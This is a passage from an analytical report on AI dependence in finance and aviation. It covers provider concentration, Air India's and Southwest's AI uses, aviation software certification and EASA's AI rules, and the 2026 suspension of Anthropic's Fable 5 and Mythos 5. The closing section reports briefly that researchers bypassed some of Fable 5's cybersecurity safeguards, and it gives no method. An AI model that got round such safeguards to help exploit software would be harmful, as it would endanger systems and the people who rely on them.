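Fallbacks also have a sector-wide limit. If one of three equal providers fails and all of its customers switch, the other two must each handle 50% more work at short notice. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), a forum co-chaired by officials from the Bank of England and the FCA, said in February that firms may have limited room to respond when a widely used AI service is disrupted, because a few companies supply most of the computing capacity. They also suggested that failures could be correlated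 between firms even where their models differ, for example because fast, autonomous systems share the same points of attack. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) state that these are members' views, not the regulators'. But the Bank's Financial Policy Committee reached a similar view in November, when the *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described frontier AI as deepening interconnections "through common technologies and providers".

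Moving from one dominant provider to three probably lowers the sector's overall risk, because the worst single failure would affect less of the work. The reduction is smaller if the three providers share data centres or their customers rely on the same backup.

The FCA now expects firms to keep fallback options and to understand their supplier concentration, including reliance on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). A bank can do this for its own contracts, but it can learn little about its competitors' choices from a combined share for three unnamed providers.

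## Air India and Southwest: where airlines use general-purpose models

Air India and Southwest Airlines, a large US carrier, use general-purpose models mainly in customer service and software development. Neither has described using one to control an aircraft. Most of the evidence comes from the airlines and their suppliers, which have an interest in reporting success, and it gives much more detail about what the models do than about how often they make mistakes.

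The stakes depend largely on how directly a use affects a flight. A chatbot's mistake may cost a passenger money, while a mistake in maintenance planning can delay an aircraft or let it depart in the wrong condition. The table lists the two airlines' uses from least to most directly connected to a flight. Dispatch, in the last row, means preparing and releasing each flight, including planning its route and fuel.

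| Area | In use | On trial or in progress | Announced only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and service | Air India: customer assistant, refund and name-change agents. Southwest: flight search in ChatGPT | – | Southwest: more of the booking process in ChatGPT |
| Software development | Air India: Claude Code. Southwest: Kiro | Southwest: move to Amazon's cloud | Southwest: "agent-enabled" systems by 2028 |
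| Crew, disruption and maintenance planning | Air India: check of the software for pilots' duty hours, voice agent for disrupted passengers | Southwest: agents in operations, without details | – |
| Dispatch and flight | Air India: agent that turns regulations into checklists for crews | – | – |

Air India also has more than 30 agent-led workflows in progress, according to its *Rebuilding the digital core* (2026), which does not break them down by area.

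### Air India's customer assistant

Air India launched its customer assistant, AI.g, in May 2023. It runs on OpenAI models that the airline rents through Microsoft's Azure cloud. An older, undated Microsoft account describes the model as "primarily GPT-4", but Microsoft's *How Azure AI helped Air India reinvent customer service* (2026) does not specify a version. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the airline has probably changed models since.

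If a passenger asks whether she can bring her Labrador, AI.g looks up Air India's pet policy before it answers. The model can also trigger actions in the airline's systems. When AI.g cannot handle a request on its own, it passes the conversation to an employee.

In February 2026, Microsoft put the traffic at about 40,000 queries a day, of which 3%, or about 1,200, went to staff. Air India reported more than 18,000 sessions a day in April, so a typical session would contain about two queries. The airline had counted more than 17 million queries in total by the start of April, and Express Computer's *Air India rolls out AI-powered mobile app enhancements* put the total at more than 26 million in July. That increase of about nine million in three to four months is 75,000 to 100,000 queries a day, roughly twice the February rate, so either use grew quickly or the airline changed what it counts.

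Air India calls the other 97% its containment rate, the share of queries that end without human intervention. This rate doesn't measure accuracy, since a passenger who receives the wrong baggage allowance and believes it counts as contained, and one who gives up and closes the chat may count too. The two measures are easy to confuse. Campaign Asia's *Why international airlines want a piece of Air India's chatbot technology* (2024) gave the assistant's accuracy as about 93%, the figure Microsoft had reported for questions answered automatically.

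Customers can choose between AI.g and a person. Satya Ramaswamy, Air India's chief digital and technology officer, said AI.g takes about half of all contacts, according to Deccan Herald's *Air India AI*. So of every 100 contacts, staff handle about 50 from customers who chose a person, plus one or two that AI.g passes on. If AI.g failed and all its users turned to staff, their workload would almost double. According to Microsoft's older account, AI.g had let the airline expand customer support without a matching increase in staff, so the airline may have few people to spare.

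AI.g is probably infrastructure for customer service by the three tests applied earlier to JPMorgan's platform. The contact centre depends on it, queues would grow without it, and a replacement would need testing on the more than 1,300 kinds of question it handles. An outage would do the most damage on a day of cancelled flights, when passengers have the most questions.

### Agents that issue refunds and change names

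Air India has also given AI agents some authority over money and tickets. It uses Salesforce's Agentforce to process refunds and correct passengers' names. For a name change, the system checks whether the passenger is eligible, starts reissuing the ticket and sends out the new one.

Business Standard's *Air India expands Salesforce's AI use to streamline customer services* (2026) reported in September that, according to Salesforce, the refund agent had cut turnaround from about 14 days to four hours, and name updates now take 30 minutes instead of three days. In February, Microsoft had described refund agents at Air India as a trial. If both companies meant the same project, it went from trial to regular use in about seven months.

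These are large gains in speed, but Salesforce gave no figure for wrong refunds. It did describe a safeguard for a related system that answers customers' emails. In eligible cases, that system generates a reply only when its confidence exceeds 95%, with human oversight "where required". How well this threshold prevents errors depends on whether the confidence scores are accurate. If replies scored at 96% are right 96% of the time, one in 25 is still wrong, and the share is higher if the system is overconfident. Air India could check the scores by having staff review a random sample of replies that passed the threshold, since customers are unlikely to report every mistake, especially overly generous refunds.

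### Southwest's flight search in ChatGPT

For customer service, Southwest instead made its flights available inside an assistant that many customers already use. On 6 October 2026, Southwest Airlines (2026) launched a plugin that lets ChatGPT look up the airline's flights. The airline called the plugin the first step in a phased approach to AI-powered booking with OpenAI and Amazon Web Services.

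Travellers can use Southwest's ChatGPT plug-in to ask for flight times and fares, compare trips or request suggestions for a destination, but they must book on Southwest's website. *Southwest Adds ChatGPT Plug-In* (Vasile, 2026) reports that deeper integration is planned, and that Southwest warns customers that fares and availability may change after a search.

Sending customers to Southwest's website limits the damage from an error. If ChatGPT confuses two dates or quotes an old fare, the traveller can notice before she pays. If OpenAI had an outage, Southwest would lose some enquiries, but customers could still book directly. Both protections would weaken if ChatGPT completed the purchase, and it could then buy the wrong ticket. The plugin is therefore a convenience for now, but it would matter more if more customers started their searches there.

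### Coding agents

Both airlines also use agents to write software. Air India's developers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can edit a program's files as well as suggest changes. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the tool helps the airline produce custom software faster and at lower cost, and Ramaswamy called it "a revolutionary tool for our developers" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic embeds AI tool into Air India*), but neither statement included figures for Air India. Ramaswamy told the news agency PTI, in an interview carried by Deccan Herald, that the airline was reviewing all its software for systems it could build itself with coding agents.

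Southwest uses Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services. Amazon (2026) reported in June that more than 2,700 developers use it to build features, automate tests and set up cloud systems. One of their main tasks is modernising Southwest.com, where customers finish the bookings they start in ChatGPT. Amazon said some tasks that used to take hours now take minutes with Kiro. The company did not name the model behind Kiro or report how many faults reach the live website.

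A coding agent poses different risks from a customer assistant. If Claude Code is unavailable for a day, Air India's developers work more slowly and passengers notice nothing. However, faulty code it wrote last month keeps running whether or not the agent is available, and switching to a fallback model doesn't fix it.

Human review is the main safeguard. Amazon said Southwest's engineers remain responsible for guiding the agents, for validating their work and for the outcome. Review gets harder as the agents write more, since an engineer who used to review 200 lines a day may now have 1,000. According to Microsoft's *Elevating Customer Experience with Bold AI Innovation*, Air India has also automated part of the approval process, using an agent to check proposed IT changes against security and stress tests. The agent could catch faults a tired reviewer would miss, but if one model writes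 a change and a similar model approves it, both may overlook the same problem.

Southwest's larger plan is to move from mostly on-premises systems to a cloud-based, "AI- and agent-enabled" architecture on Amazon Web Services by 2028. Amazon published *AWS Selected as Southwest Airlines Preferred Cloud Provider* in March 2023. More than three years later, the airline still described its systems as largely on-premises, so much of the work remains.

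The move could make Southwest's systems more reliable, but it would also make the airline more dependent on one cloud provider. A problem at Amazon that might affect some of Southwest's systems today could, after the move, affect ticket sales, daily operations and the tools engineers use to repair them on the same day. The severity would depend on whether Southwest spreads the systems across separate data centres and can run the essential ones elsewhere.

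Air India's AI suppliers are more varied. It uses OpenAI's models for customer questions, Anthropic's for coding and Salesforce's product for refunds. As with the insurer in the previous section, using several suppliers makes all the services less likely to fail at once, but it doesn't give Air India an automatic replacement for any of them.

### Planning software, old and new

Airlines used AI for planning long before ChatGPT, so an "AI-powered" planning tool does not necessarily contain a general-purpose model. It may be an optimiser, which searches for the best plan that satisfies a set of rules. For example, an airline can assign ten aircraft to ten routes in 3,628,800 ways, too many for a planner to compare by hand. An optimiser can rule out every plan that sends an aircraft to an airport where it cannot get its next inspection, then choose the cheapest of the rest. Jeppesen's *Pratt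 & Whitney Inspection Issue* describes a product of this kind that recalculates a whole fleet's schedule when an airline has to ground several aircraft.

Prediction software instead uses past data to estimate, for example, how likely a pump is to fail within the next 50 flights. Engineers can compare these estimates with what later happened to the pumps. NBAA (2024), the US business-aviation association, also points operators to official guidance on systems that monitor an aircraft's health, in a circular from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration.

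A general-purpose model is more flexible than an optimiser because it can read a technician's note that isn't in a standard format, but its output is harder to check. A few lines of code can confirm that an optimiser's plan follows its rules, but confirming that a model's summary left out nothing important usually requires reading the original.

It can be hard to tell these technologies apart from the outside, as with Alaska Airlines' maintenance-planning tool, Tailsight. In April 2026, Alaska Airlines (2026) announced an investment in the company that makes it, after nearly two years of joint work. Tailsight combines flight schedules, staffing, parts and the capabilities of each maintenance station, and a "high-speed optimization engine" helps planners compare plans. The announcement names no language model and gives no results. Aviation Week's *Tailsight*, a marketplace listing, mentions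 machine learning algorithms and schedules that respect constraints.

All of this fits an optimiser with some prediction software attached. Tailsight could still use a general-purpose model elsewhere, perhaps to read planners' notes, but there is no good reason to count it as an example of an airline product that uses one. The same caution applies to Aer Lingus. Aviation Week's *Aer Lingus Accelerates AI-Powered Maintenance Planning* reports that the airline is introducing a tool that generates optimised maintenance plans from flight schedules, aircraft availability and staffing.

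Airlines' deals with OpenAI are clearer about the technology but vaguer about what it will be used for. PhocusWire reported that Air New Zealand was giving 3,500 staff access to ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of ChatGPT, and that Emirates and Singapore Airlines had also made agreements with OpenAI. The stated aims include better operations and customer service. The number of staff with access measures adoption, not operational results such as fewer delays or faster repairs.

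Air India also had a more specific operational use for generative AI, which was checking its duty-time software. In 2025, the airline had to apply revised Indian rules on how long pilots may work. Experienced pilots translate such rules into internal specifications, which developers turn into software. A mistake at either step could lead the airline to schedule a tired pilot illegally. Ramaswamy told PTI that Air India used generative AI to compare the rules, specifications and software, and to write test cases, especially for unusual situations.

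Such software tends to go wrong in unusual situations. Suppose a rule limits a pilot's shift to 13 hours, or 11 if any part of it falls between 2 a.m. and 6 a.m. A program might handle daytime and overnight shifts correctly but make a mistake when a shift starts at 5:59 a.m. or when the pilot crosses a time zone. A model can quickly write hundreds of test cases like these.

Ramaswamy said the airline made several fixes before the rules were then introduced smoothly, and he called AI a critical help. He did not say how many of the fixes came from the AI check or how many faults remained. Still, this is a comparatively safe use of a model, because a false alarm takes up some of an engineer's time and a missed fault leaves the software no worse than before, provided the airline has kept its other tests.

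### The uses nearest to flight

Microsoft describes an Air India agent that helps pilots and cabin crew interpret regulations and produces simplified checklists for their flights. The agent may drop an exception when it simplifies a regulation. Microsoft does not give an error rate or explain who approves a checklist before a crew uses it. Air India also gives pilots a "digital companion" called AI FlightPro, but its description is too brief to tell whether it contains a general-purpose model.

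These tools inform people and do not operate the aircraft. Regulators certify the software that helps fly an aircraft, which keeps general-purpose models out of that role for now. A tool on the ground can still influence which aircraft flies where and what the crew knows about it.

### How a wrong summary could reach an aircraft

Maintenance involves a lot of reading and writing, so it is an obvious place to use language models. According to McKinsey's *The generative AI opportunity in airline maintenance*, technicians spend about 60% of their time on research, troubleshooting and reports. When McKinsey wrote the article, airlines' experiments with language models were still early and mostly concerned customers and revenue. The following example is hypothetical.

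One evening, a technician finds a faulty anti-ice valve on an aircraft's engine. The valve lets hot air warm the engine's inlet to prevent ice from building up. The airline's rules allow the aircraft to fly for a few days before the repair if the valve is locked open or closed. Locking it open burns more fuel but allows flight in icing weather, while locking it closed means the aircraft must stay out of icing weather. The technician locks the valve closed and records this in the aircraft's log.

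Overnight, a general-purpose model summarises the open faults on 100 aircraft for the morning planners. The summary for one aircraft lists a valve as locked open.

A maintenance controller reviews the summaries first. If she compares this one with the log, she corrects it and nobody else is affected. But she has 100 to read, and the summaries have been right for weeks. If she accepts it without checking, a planner enters a fuel penalty into the optimiser but no weather restriction. The optimiser, working correctly, then assigns the aircraft to a northern route with icing in the forecast, which satisfies every rule the planner entered.

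The dispatcher preparing the flight is the next person who could catch the mistake. If he reads the technician's original entry beside the forecast, he sees the conflict and asks for another aircraft, and the flight may leave an hour late. If his screen shows the model's summary instead, he sees no problem with the plan.

The captain then reads the aircraft's log before departure. If she notices that the valve is locked closed, she refuses the aircraft for that route, and the passengers wait while the airline finds a replacement. If she misses it too, the airline has released the aircraft into weather it was not allowed to enter. This may not cause an accident, since the crew might avoid the ice, but the flight has lost a safety margin that the rules required.

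The opposite mistake would be expensive but less dangerous. If the technician had locked the valve open and the model wrote "closed", the airline might keep a usable aircraft off the northern route and delay or cancel a flight.

How often the dangerous mistake gets through depends on whether the three people check independently. Suppose one summary in 1,000 contains an error this serious. At 100 summaries a day, that is about 36 errors a year. Suppose each person misses one error in ten. If all three compare the plan with the original record, and their misses are unrelated, about one error in 1,000 gets past them, or one every 27 years. If the dispatcher sees only the summary, he can't catch the error, and one gets through about every three years. If the captain also relies on the summary, the airline wrongly releases three or four aircraft a year.

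These rates are invented, and people also misread maintenance records without AI. A model might reduce the total number of mistakes, for example by flagging records that contradict each other, a use McKinsey also suggests. But an airline that keeps the same three people in the process could still lose most of the protection they provide by giving them all the same summary. Showing the technician's original entry beside the summary at each stage would preserve much of that protection, as long as people still read the entry.

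## Why aviation safety rules keep these models out of the cockpit

European and US regulators ask anyone who wants to install software in an aircraft how badly it could fail, how the developers know that it works, and whether the copy in the aircraft is the one they tested. They don't ban language models from the cockpit by name, but a company that rents a frontier model can't currently give good answers to the last two questions for any function whose failure would be serious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules, is now writing rules specifically for AI.

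### How aviation software gets approved

Before anyone writes code, engineers ask what would happen if a function failed in the worst possible way, which often means giving a wrong output without warning. The answer determines how rare the failure must be and how much evidence the developers must produce. The table gives the conventional limits for large passenger aircraft and the matching software levels in DO-178C, the standard that European and US regulators both accept.

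| Class | Worst effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to work reliably | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
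| No safety effect | Inconvenience, such as a failed film screen | None | E |

The limit applies to failure of the function as a whole. The software level sets how rigorously developers must work and does not assign a failure rate to the program.

Suppose an aircraft needs a horn that sounds when the wheels are up, the aircraft is below 800 feet and the engines are near idle. Developers write this as a numbered requirement and link it to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also trace each line of code back to a requirement, and must remove or justify any line that serves none. At level A, the tests must also show that each of the three conditions can change the result on its own. That takes four tests. In one, all three conditions are true and the horn should sound. In the other three, each with a different condition false, it should stay silent.

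The manufacturer then freezes the approved version of the software. If someone later changes a value from 800 feet to 700, the developers have to work out what else the change affects, repeat the relevant tests and identify the result as a new version. Banks also validate their models, but few have to trace each line of code to a requirement.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) says that graded levels like these let aviation companies carry evidence of safety from one product to another, and that agentic AI is at the start of the same process.

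### Why testing cannot prove one in a billion

A manufacturer that relied on test flights instead of this work would need about three billion hours without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the system fails less than once in a billion hours. If a system fails at a rate of *p* per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* hours is about e^(−*pn*). To rule out a rate of *p* with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%, so *pn* must be at least 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20). This is called the rule of three, and it also applies to the bank that found no errors in 100 test disputes.

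One aircraft flying continuously would need about 342,000 years to log the required 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and the hours already flown might not count as evidence for a new version of the software.

Testing is more useful for functions whose failure would be less serious. The limit for a major failure is one per 100,000 flight hours. Showing that a system meets it takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 aircraft could fly in a year. For a minor failure, it takes 3,000 hours, which one aircraft could fly in a year.

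If a simulated flight hour cost a cent, a large company could afford the $30 million needed for three billion of them. But the result would hold only if those hours were a fair sample of real flying, including the rare combinations of weather, faults and human mistakes that cause accidents. A simulator mostly contains situations that somebody thought to include. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, draws on EASA's guidance to argue that no finite set of tests can certify correct behaviour across a very large range of possible inputs.

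### Design evidence and independent barriers

Certification relies on evidence about how engineers built a system and on barriers that limit the damage when part of it fails. The rules for large aircraft require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

Suppose two systems can each perform a vital function, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is well within the limit. The manufacturer could feasibly test each system for 300,000 hours instead of testing the pair for three billion hours.

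The calculation assumes that the two systems' failures are unrelated. If just one in 1,000 of the first system's failures has a cause that also disables the second, such as the loss of a shared power supply, the two fail together about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the allowed rate. Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes, including the same programming mistake in both systems. Two copies of one language model would add little protection against a wrong answer, since both would tend to misread the same question.

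A conventional program can also block unsafe output from a neural network. For example, a network might output a rate of descent, and a small, fully verified program might reject any rate outside safe limits and switch to an older system. This works because engineers can specify the limits. If a pilot asks a language model whether she can continue to Dublin with a particular fault, the answer may be a paragraph of advice. A program that could reliably separate good advice from bad would need to contain nearly as much knowledge as the model.

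Mathematical proof is another possibility, at least for small networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes Reluplex, the first solver of its type designed for deep neural networks. Researchers used it to check ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system. Each network had five numerical inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and 300 hidden neurons. A frontier model has billions of parameters and accepts any text, and nobody has produced a comparable proof for one.

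### Which steps a rented model fails

The first step, classifying the function, is the same for AI as for anything else. The landing-gear horn has the same failure class whether it uses 20 lines of code or a language model.

The first problem is tracing requirements to parts of the model. No identifiable part of a language model carries out the 800-foot rule, so a developer can't link the requirement to anything. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledged that the behaviour of systems that learn from data may be hard to describe fully through requirements.

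EASA proposes to substitute learning assurance, which examines the data and the training process as well as the finished system. The classic development process is often drawn as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests up the other. EASA adds a second V for the data and the training, making a W. Developers have to show that the data represents the conditions the system will meet, and that the model performs well on cases it has not seen.

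Engineers must first define the conditions in which an AI system will operate. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) treats this description, called the operational design domain, as central to learning assurance. For a camera that recognises runways, it might cover paved runways at least 30 metres wide, in daylight, with at least five kilometres of visibility. Engineers can then check whether the training data include enough images of wet runways or low sun.

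Such a boundary is much harder to draw around a general-purpose model, because a user can type anything. An avionics company could restrict the model to questions about one aircraft's manuals, but pilots would still phrase their questions in countless ways. The company also can't inspect the training data of a model it rents. EASA suggests that authorities ask how an applicant selected, labelled and protected its data, and whether the data is representative. A customer of OpenAI or Anthropic could not answer most of those questions.

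Freezing the approved version is difficult too. EASA's current proposal does not permit a certified system to keep learning while in operation, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Developers may retrain it offline and introduce the update through a controlled, documented change. A rented model doesn't necessarily learn from its users' conversations, so it might satisfy the ban on learning in operation. The requirement for controlled changes is harder to meet, because the provider decides when to change or retire the model. Even if the provider promises a fixed version, the customer cannot examine the provider's servers to confirm this. An aircraft may stay in service for 25 years, far longer than providers usually offer a model.

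A hosted model that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about one flight hour in 1,000. If losing the function counted as a major failure, the limit would be one in 100,000, so the model's downtime would be roughly 100 times the limit, not counting failures of the aircraft's data link.

A manufacturer could avoid the hosting and freezing problems by installing an open-weight model on a computer in the aircraft. With suitable settings, it could probably also make the model give the same answer to the same question every time, although this would not make a wrong answer safer. The manufacturer would still have no way to trace requirements to the model's parameters, and it would rarely have the full training data.

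### What EASA has proposed

EASA's AI levels describe how people and machines divide work. At Level 0, the system gathers and analyses information in the background, without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision. At Level 1, it helps a person understand a situation or choose what to do. At Level 2, it can make decisions or act automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, it may operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

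A language model that answered a crew's questions would be at Level 1. If it could also change the radio frequency while the pilot watched, it would be at Level 2. The failure class still applies alongside the level. EASA told Halldale that safety impact is an additional criterion for how much assurance a system needs, as it is for conventional systems. Wrong advice about an engine fire, for example, could have a severe effect even if it came from a Level 1 system and the pilot made the decision.

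EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and two kinds of machine learning. In supervised learning, developers train a model on labelled examples, such as photographs marked "runway" or "no runway". In unsupervised learning, the model finds patterns in unlabelled data, such as unusual readings from an engine. EASA plans to extend the framework to generative AI later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

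The proposal is not yet law. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. The rules EASA intends to amend include those on aircrew, air traffic controllers' licences, airports and ground handling, according to its terms of reference for the work, so the eventual requirements could reach well beyond the cockpit.

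In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of the third issue of its AI concept paper, which is non-binding guidance. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the 239-page draft, reports that large language models are also in scope. The draft apparently leaves some room for off-the-shelf models in less critical uses, if they perform well under careful evaluation. Language models are therefore covered only in EASA's exploratory guidance, not in its formally proposed rules.

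The first AI systems in aircraft are likely to do much narrower jobs. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected runway-overrun alerts to come first, followed by the detection of other aircraft. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035, though this is his account of the agency's plans rather than an official deadline.

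### The AI Act and the American approach

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight. For aviation products, it mostly leaves these to aviation law. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that aviation rules on AI safety components must take those requirements into account. EASA's notice presents the November proposal as a response to the Act's requirements.

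A manufacturer of an AI landing aid would therefore deal mainly with EASA, through the certification process it already knows. An airline that used AI to screen job applicants would be directly subject to the AI Act, like any other employer. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law meant to simplify how the AI rules take effect, has since amended both the AI Act and the basic aviation regulation.

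The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied more on existing rules. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA favoured introducing AI gradually, starting where the risks are lower. It distinguished learned AI, which developers train and then leave unchanged, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use, and treated learning AI as a harder problem. EASA makes a similar distinction and rules out learning during operation.

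EASA and the FAA would require similar things of a language model, though their approaches differ in form. EASA is writing a framework for AI across all of aviation, while the FAA's roadmap is a plan for developing its methods. Both start from the same failure classes and the same software standard, and European and American standards bodies have a joint working group on AI. A US manufacturer that wanted to put a rented model in charge of a critical function would face the same problems with evidence as a European one.

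### Tools that stop short of the aircraft

Much of the work behind a flight happens on the ground, where people can check a model's output before anyone relies on it. Under EASA's 2026 paper, an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need its own approval, called qualification, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If the organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

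When a coding agent drafts the program for the landing-gear horn, the finished code has to pass the same reviews and tests as code written by a person, so no one needs to understand how the model produced it. If the agent sets the horn to sound below 80 feet instead of 800, the test at 500 feet fails because the horn stays silent, and the mistake never reaches an aircraft.

This protection weakens if the agent also writes the tests. An agent that misread the requirement as 80 feet may test the horn at 60 feet, where the faulty program works correctly. An engineer then has to compare the code and the tests with the original requirement. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires someone other than the author to carry out many of the checks.

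Models can also help with certification paperwork. AVweb describes Xcert AI, a tool that assists engineers with certification and compliance requirements. The relevant material is extensive, and *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (2025) lists EU regulations, EASA's specifications and special conditions, and industry standards. An engineer can look up every clause a model cites, but omissions are harder to notice, so a tool that determines which requirements apply needs more scrutiny than one that finds the text of a requirement the engineer already knows.

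Maintenance technicians must work from approved data, usually the manufacturer's manuals, and an authorised person has to certify the work. Suppose a model drafts a job card that says to tighten a bolt to 45 newton metres where the manual specifies 54. If an engineer checks each step against the manual before issuing the card, the engineer catches the error and the model has only saved some typing. If the technician works straight from the draft, the airline is relying on the model for a safety-related instruction, even if it calls the model a drafting tool.

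Air traffic controllers have much less time to check a model's suggestions. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists detecting and resolving conflicts between aircraft among AI's possible uses. If a model suggests that one of two converging aircraft should climb, the controller may have less than a minute to consider whether the new height creates a conflict with a third. The tool saves her little time if she works through the whole problem herself, but accepting the suggestion at a glance means relying on it. Separate conflict alarms on the ground and collision-avoidance equipment in the aircraft may still catch a mistake, but both are last-minute protections.

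### Whether advisory tools should face lighter rules

EASA already accepts that lower-risk applications should advance faster, so the disagreement is mostly about which tools belong in that group. One argument for lighter rules is that an advisory tool cannot do much harm if a trained professional makes the decision. This would apply to FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organise information and compare options. "The pilot remains the decision-maker," the company said, according to AVweb. Another argument is the cost of heavy requirements. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports that aviation companies are assessing whether compliance costs could slow development.

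Keeping a useful tool out of the cockpit can also leave crews worse off. EASA says some AI applications can improve safety in ways that conventional methods cannot. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the June draft would let a system with a demonstrated net safety benefit qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

The European and international pilots' associations, ECA and IFALPA, argue in their joint paper *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* that AI on board aircraft, in air traffic control and in maintenance must meet the same standard as any other system. They consider "black box" systems, whose reasoning nobody can understand or trace, unsuitable for these uses. That would rule out today's frontier models even as advisers. The associations have an interest in preserving pilots' authority, but they also reasonably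 warn that pilots may rely too heavily on automated systems and that AI may invent answers without making this clear.

Whether an AI tool makes flights safer can depend on how alert crews stay, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose crews without the tool overlook an important weather notice on ten flights in every 10,000. With the tool, they overlook it on only two, but the tool gives misleading advice on another ten. If crews catch the bad advice on nine of those ten, three flights in 10,000 are affected by an error, and the tool is clearly worth having. If they catch it on five, seven flights are affected, which is still an improvement. But if months of good advice have made crews less careful and they catch it on only one, 11 flights are affected, and the crews would have been safer without the tool.

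A regulator can measure whether crews catch the errors, for example by planting wrong advice in simulator sessions and counting how often pilots notice. The trials would need to include tired crews and pilots who have used the tool for months, since a first-time user will probably check everything. In its paper, EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and recommends asking whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

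The case for lighter rules is therefore strongest for ground tools whose output someone checks against an approved source, because the check doesn't depend on trusting the model. It is much weaker for advice that a pilot or controller has to act on within seconds. The unions also ask for a reliable record of exactly what a system showed its user and when. That would be fairly cheap to provide, and without it investigators could struggle to tell whether a pilot ignored good advice or followed bad advice.

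## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

A firm that rents a model can suddenly lose access to it even if the provider wants to keep selling it. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days. It returned on 1 July with an extra safeguard, so it behaved somewhat differently than before.

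### The order and the shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying system, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was the version for general use, with safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work.

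Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic received his letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time (10:21 pm in London) on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

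The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology counts as exporting it to that person's home country, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*. Anthropic therefore could not give access to a Canadian analyst at a New York bank, or to its own foreign employees.

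Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking would be particularly hard with business customers, because when a bank's software sends a request, the provider can see which bank's account it came from but usually not who typed the question. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed each bank to verify its users' nationality and block everyone else's requests.

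| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The department lets a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again worldwide |

The controls lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), but Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's clouds may have waited longer. Anthropic said it would restore access on its own services on 1 July, but gave no date for those clouds, promising only to restore access "as quickly as possible".

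### The dispute over the order

The government said it feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The bypass mattered because the safeguards were the main difference between Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

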